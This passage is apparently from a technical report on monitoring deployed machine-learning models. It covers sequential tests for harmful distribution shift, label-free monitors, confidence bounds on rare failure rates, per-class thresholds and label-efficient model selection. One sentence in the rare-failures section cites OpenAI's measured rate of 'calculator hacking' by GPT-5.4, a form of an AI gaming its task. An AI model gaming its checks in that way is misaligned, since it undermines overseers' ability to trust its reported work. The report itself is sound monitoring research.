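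Lazzaretto and colleagues also tried the method on a laboratory device in which a sensor measures light from one main source and two small LEDs. The main light passes through two polarizing filters, and the angle between them changes how much of it reaches the sensor. After 7,000 measurements, the angle moved to a new range. An ordinary regression fitted to the earlier data had explained 56% of the variation in the sensor's readings, but on the new data its squared error was almost 12 times that of a constant prediction. The invariant part did better than a constant prediction, but explained only 6% of the new variation. Adding the changing part, estimated from only eight recent measurements at a time, gave slightly better predictions than refitting the whole model. The gain was small because only one of the three dimensions was stable, so the other two still had to be estimated from recent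 data.

Lazzaretto and colleagues say the main limitation is finding the subspaces, which is sensitive to noise and requires a long run of historical data. A developer with a new product may not have that much data, or the data may vary too little to show which coefficients change.

### Continuous monitoring

The 57-label test is valid for a single look at the data. If the developers repeat it on 20 fresh batches and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Retesting the accumulated data after every new label has the same problem, and a false alarm becomes certain if the retesting continues long enough. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show this in simulations. They also try dividing the permitted chance of a false alarm among all the looks. This controls false alarms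 but loses much of the power to detect real changes, because it doesn't account for successive looks sharing most of their data.

Their own test is sequential, meaning that developers can look as often as they like:

1. Calculate an upper bound on the model's evaluation risk.
2. Choose a tolerance, the largest increase in risk that is acceptable.
3. After each new label, calculate a lower bound on the deployment risk. This bound is wide enough to hold at every time simultaneously with high probability.
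4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The test makes no assumption about the kind of shift, and it raises no alarm for harmless shifts. In an experiment with distorted images of handwritten digits, only moving the digit within the frame consistently raised the error rate by more than the ten-point tolerance, even though this distortion looks the mildest to a person. A monitor that reacted to any change in the inputs would have raised alarms for harmless distortions too.

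A test needs more labels when the developers tolerate some increase in error or are uncertain about the old error rate. Detecting the rise in error from 8.5% to 19% took 57 labels in the single test, with no tolerance and the old error rate known exactly. If the developers tolerate a five-point increase, the test must show that the error rate exceeds 13.5%, and a single test takes 264 labels. If the evaluation was also small, so that the upper bound on the old error rate is 11%, the threshold rises to 16% and a single test takes about 970 labels. A sequential test typically needs even more, because its bound has to hold every time the results are checked.

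When the distribution may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend a version of the test that tracks the average risk since release, which can be slow to reflect a late change. Suppose the error rate is 8.5% for the first 1,000 cases and then jumps to 19%. The average won't pass 13.5% until another 909 cases have arrived, even if the developers observe every outcome. One remedy is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any test does. If each test has a false-alarm chance of δ, this guarantees an average of at least 1/δ cases before a false alarm. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 cases, the developers would need a δ of 0.01%, which makes each test slower to detect a real change.

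Zhang, Cai and colleagues add prediction-powered inference to this kind of monitor. In one experiment, a small language model answered benchmark questions, with one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. Harder questions began to arrive at step 200, and the true average error passed the threshold at step 280. The monitor that used only human labels raised an alarm at around step 530, and the one that also used automatic grades did so at around step 500. Stronger automatic graders helped more, and with GPT-4.1 the alarm came at about step 450 on average. These improvements are much smaller than the halving of variance might suggest, partly because the average error over all past steps rises slowly, however precisely it is measured. The experiments also generally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high for a monitor whose alarms might take a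 product offline.

Some monitors use no deployment labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024) tests for a harmful increase in error from the inputs alone. Like other label-free estimates, this test relies on assumptions about how the model's outputs relate to its errors, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues describe those assumptions as difficult to validate. In an image experiment they ran, the true error passed the threshold at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at around step 760 and the labels-only monitor at around step 800, but a label-free monitor raised no alarm in the period studied. Label-free monitors are more useful for deciding when to collect labels than for ruling out the need for them.

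Sequential tests can also use outcomes that arrive late, but then an alarm reflects how the model performed when it made those predictions. If loan outcomes take a year, the model may have been failing for a year before the first evidence arrives. Early outcomes can also be misleading. A borrower can default on a one-year loan within three months but can't finish repaying it by then, so every outcome known at that point is a default. The lender should compare groups of loans that have all had the same amount of time to be repaid or default.

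Continuous monitoring still seems to be uncommon, even in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for post-deployment surveillance. The paper describes current practice as manual and sporadic, and proposes formal tests with a tolerance based on clinical importance.

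### Rare failures

Suppose a model produces no failures of some serious kind in n randomly chosen deployment cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). Setting that equal to 5% gives np = ln 20 ≈ 3, so with 95% confidence the rate is at most about 3/n.

| Failures found | Upper bound on the rate | Cases needed to show it is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
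| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

The rule holds only if the cases are independent and the grader recognizes every failure. One person's messages tend to resemble each other, so 30,000 messages from 300 users could be weak evidence about users in general. If the grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Developers need fewer cases if they know where failures could occur. If a failure is possible only in the 1% of conversations that mention medicines, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to 1 in 100 among those conversations, so 300 of them without a failure would be enough. This relies on the unchecked assumption that the other 99% are safe.

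Measuring a rare failure rate takes more data than bounding it. Estimating the rate to within 20% of its value with 95% confidence takes about 96 observed failures, because the relative margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of failures. OpenAI observed calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so measuring that rate this precisely would take about 273,000 graded replies. Checking a forecast of rare behaviour after release, as OpenAI did for its simulated deployments, is therefore hardly possible without an automatic grader, and the grader's own mistakes then need checking.

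### A guarantee for every class

Developers need even more data when they want a guarantee for each of many groups. Han and colleagues calculate how much for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. Such a classifier includes a label in the set if the label's score is below the threshold for that class. The developers choose each threshold so that the set contains the right label for at least, say, 90% of the cases in that class. After an unrestricted shift, they need labeled deployment data to find the new thresholds.

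With K classes and a permitted error of ε in each threshold, Han and colleagues show that the number of labels must grow in proportion to

K × log K / ε²

when the developers decide in advance how many to collect from each class. The factor K is there because every class needs its own labels. The log K is the price of getting all the thresholds right at once, since with more classes there are more chances for one of them to go wrong. Halving the permitted error quadruples the total.

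They also calculate how many labels a class needs before its threshold is useful. With fewer, the only safe choice is to include the class in every set. For 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence in all the thresholds together, a class needs m labels with 0.9ᵐ ≤ 0.05/120, by much the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. This gives m = 74 per class, or 4,440 labels in total. With 600 classes, it would be 96 per class and 57,600 in total.

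These counts assume that the developers can ask for labelled examples of a given class. If they have to label whatever arrives, they need about 14,800 labels to get 74 examples of a class that makes up 0.5% of inputs. In one experiment with 345 classes, the developers' quota was 91 labels per class, or 31,395 in total. Labelling that many cases from a stream in which the most common classes were ten times as frequent as the rarest still left 59% of the thresholds unusable on average.

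Setting new thresholds from a small amount of new data can be worse than keeping the old ones. Han and colleagues tested a classifier of human actions on people it hadn't seen before, and measured coverage in the worst tenth of the 60 classes. The old thresholds gave 79.3%. New thresholds based on 19 labels per class, without the high-confidence guarantee, gave 75.7%, and they needed about 42 labels per class to overtake the old ones. The old thresholds were biased by the shift, but they were based on more data, which mattered more when there were few new labels.

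### Sharing labels between checking and intervening

Developers who find a problem also need labels to decide what to do about it. Comparing two models on the same inputs can take few labels, because only the inputs on which they disagree affect which is more accurate. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers. The original model, with 81% accuracy on the deployment mix, is the only one right on 3% of them, and the rival that scored 90% is the only one right on 12%. The models then disagree on 15% of the questions, and the rival is right on 80% of those. Developers who grade only the disagreements need about 15 labels to distinguish 80% from an even split. With random sampling, they would have to grade about 100 questions to find 15 disagreements.

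Those 15 labels provide almost no information about either model's accuracy, because both models could be wrong on the 85% of inputs where they agree. Serving both purposes requires labeling a random sample as well, or at least giving every input a known chance of selection.

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PORTAL, a method that uses labels to decide whether to keep the existing model or use one of several adjusted versions on each new batch of inputs. Each label provides evidence about all the versions at once. PORTAL requests labels where the versions disagree and the answer could change the decision. It stops when the remaining labels can't change the decision or when the possible gain is too small to justify another label.

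For two candidates, the expected gain in accuracy from further labels is at most

(√(d² + s²) − d) / 2

where d is the leader's estimated advantage and s is the standard deviation of the uncertainty about it. If s is three points and the leader is nine points ahead, more labels can add at most 0.24 points on average, or 24 right answers in 10,000. If the leader is one point ahead, they can add up to 1.1 points.

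This control was useful in some experiments and unnecessary in others. One adjustment rescales the network's internal features to suit each batch, and averages its answers over an image and its mirror image. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it worked well when the styles were mixed or came in blocks. When images of the same class arrived together, its accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unadjusted model and 51.3% for PORTAL. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, PORTAL used about 612 labels to reach 79.3%, while a simpler selection rule used 7,065 for almost the same result. Always using the adjustment would have given 79.7% with no labels, but the developers couldn't have known this beforehand, and the 612 labels guarded against the adjustment failing as it had on PACS.

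Choosing which inputs to label can also bias a comparison between two versions of a model enough to reverse it, in which case more labels make the wrong choice more likely. For example, if one version is truly two points better but the selected inputs make the other look three points better, a formula from Zhang, Li and colleagues puts the chance of picking the worse version at 73% after 100 labels and 97% after 1,000, assuming a standard deviation of 0.5 per label.

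PORTAL reuses the same labels to train better versions for later batches. In the PACS experiments, this raised accuracy from 59.7% to 72.6%. A label is a fair test only of a model that hasn't yet been trained on it, so PORTAL fixes all the predictions before it collects a label, compares them with it, and only then trains on it. The newly trained version's accuracy must be measured on the labels in the next batch.
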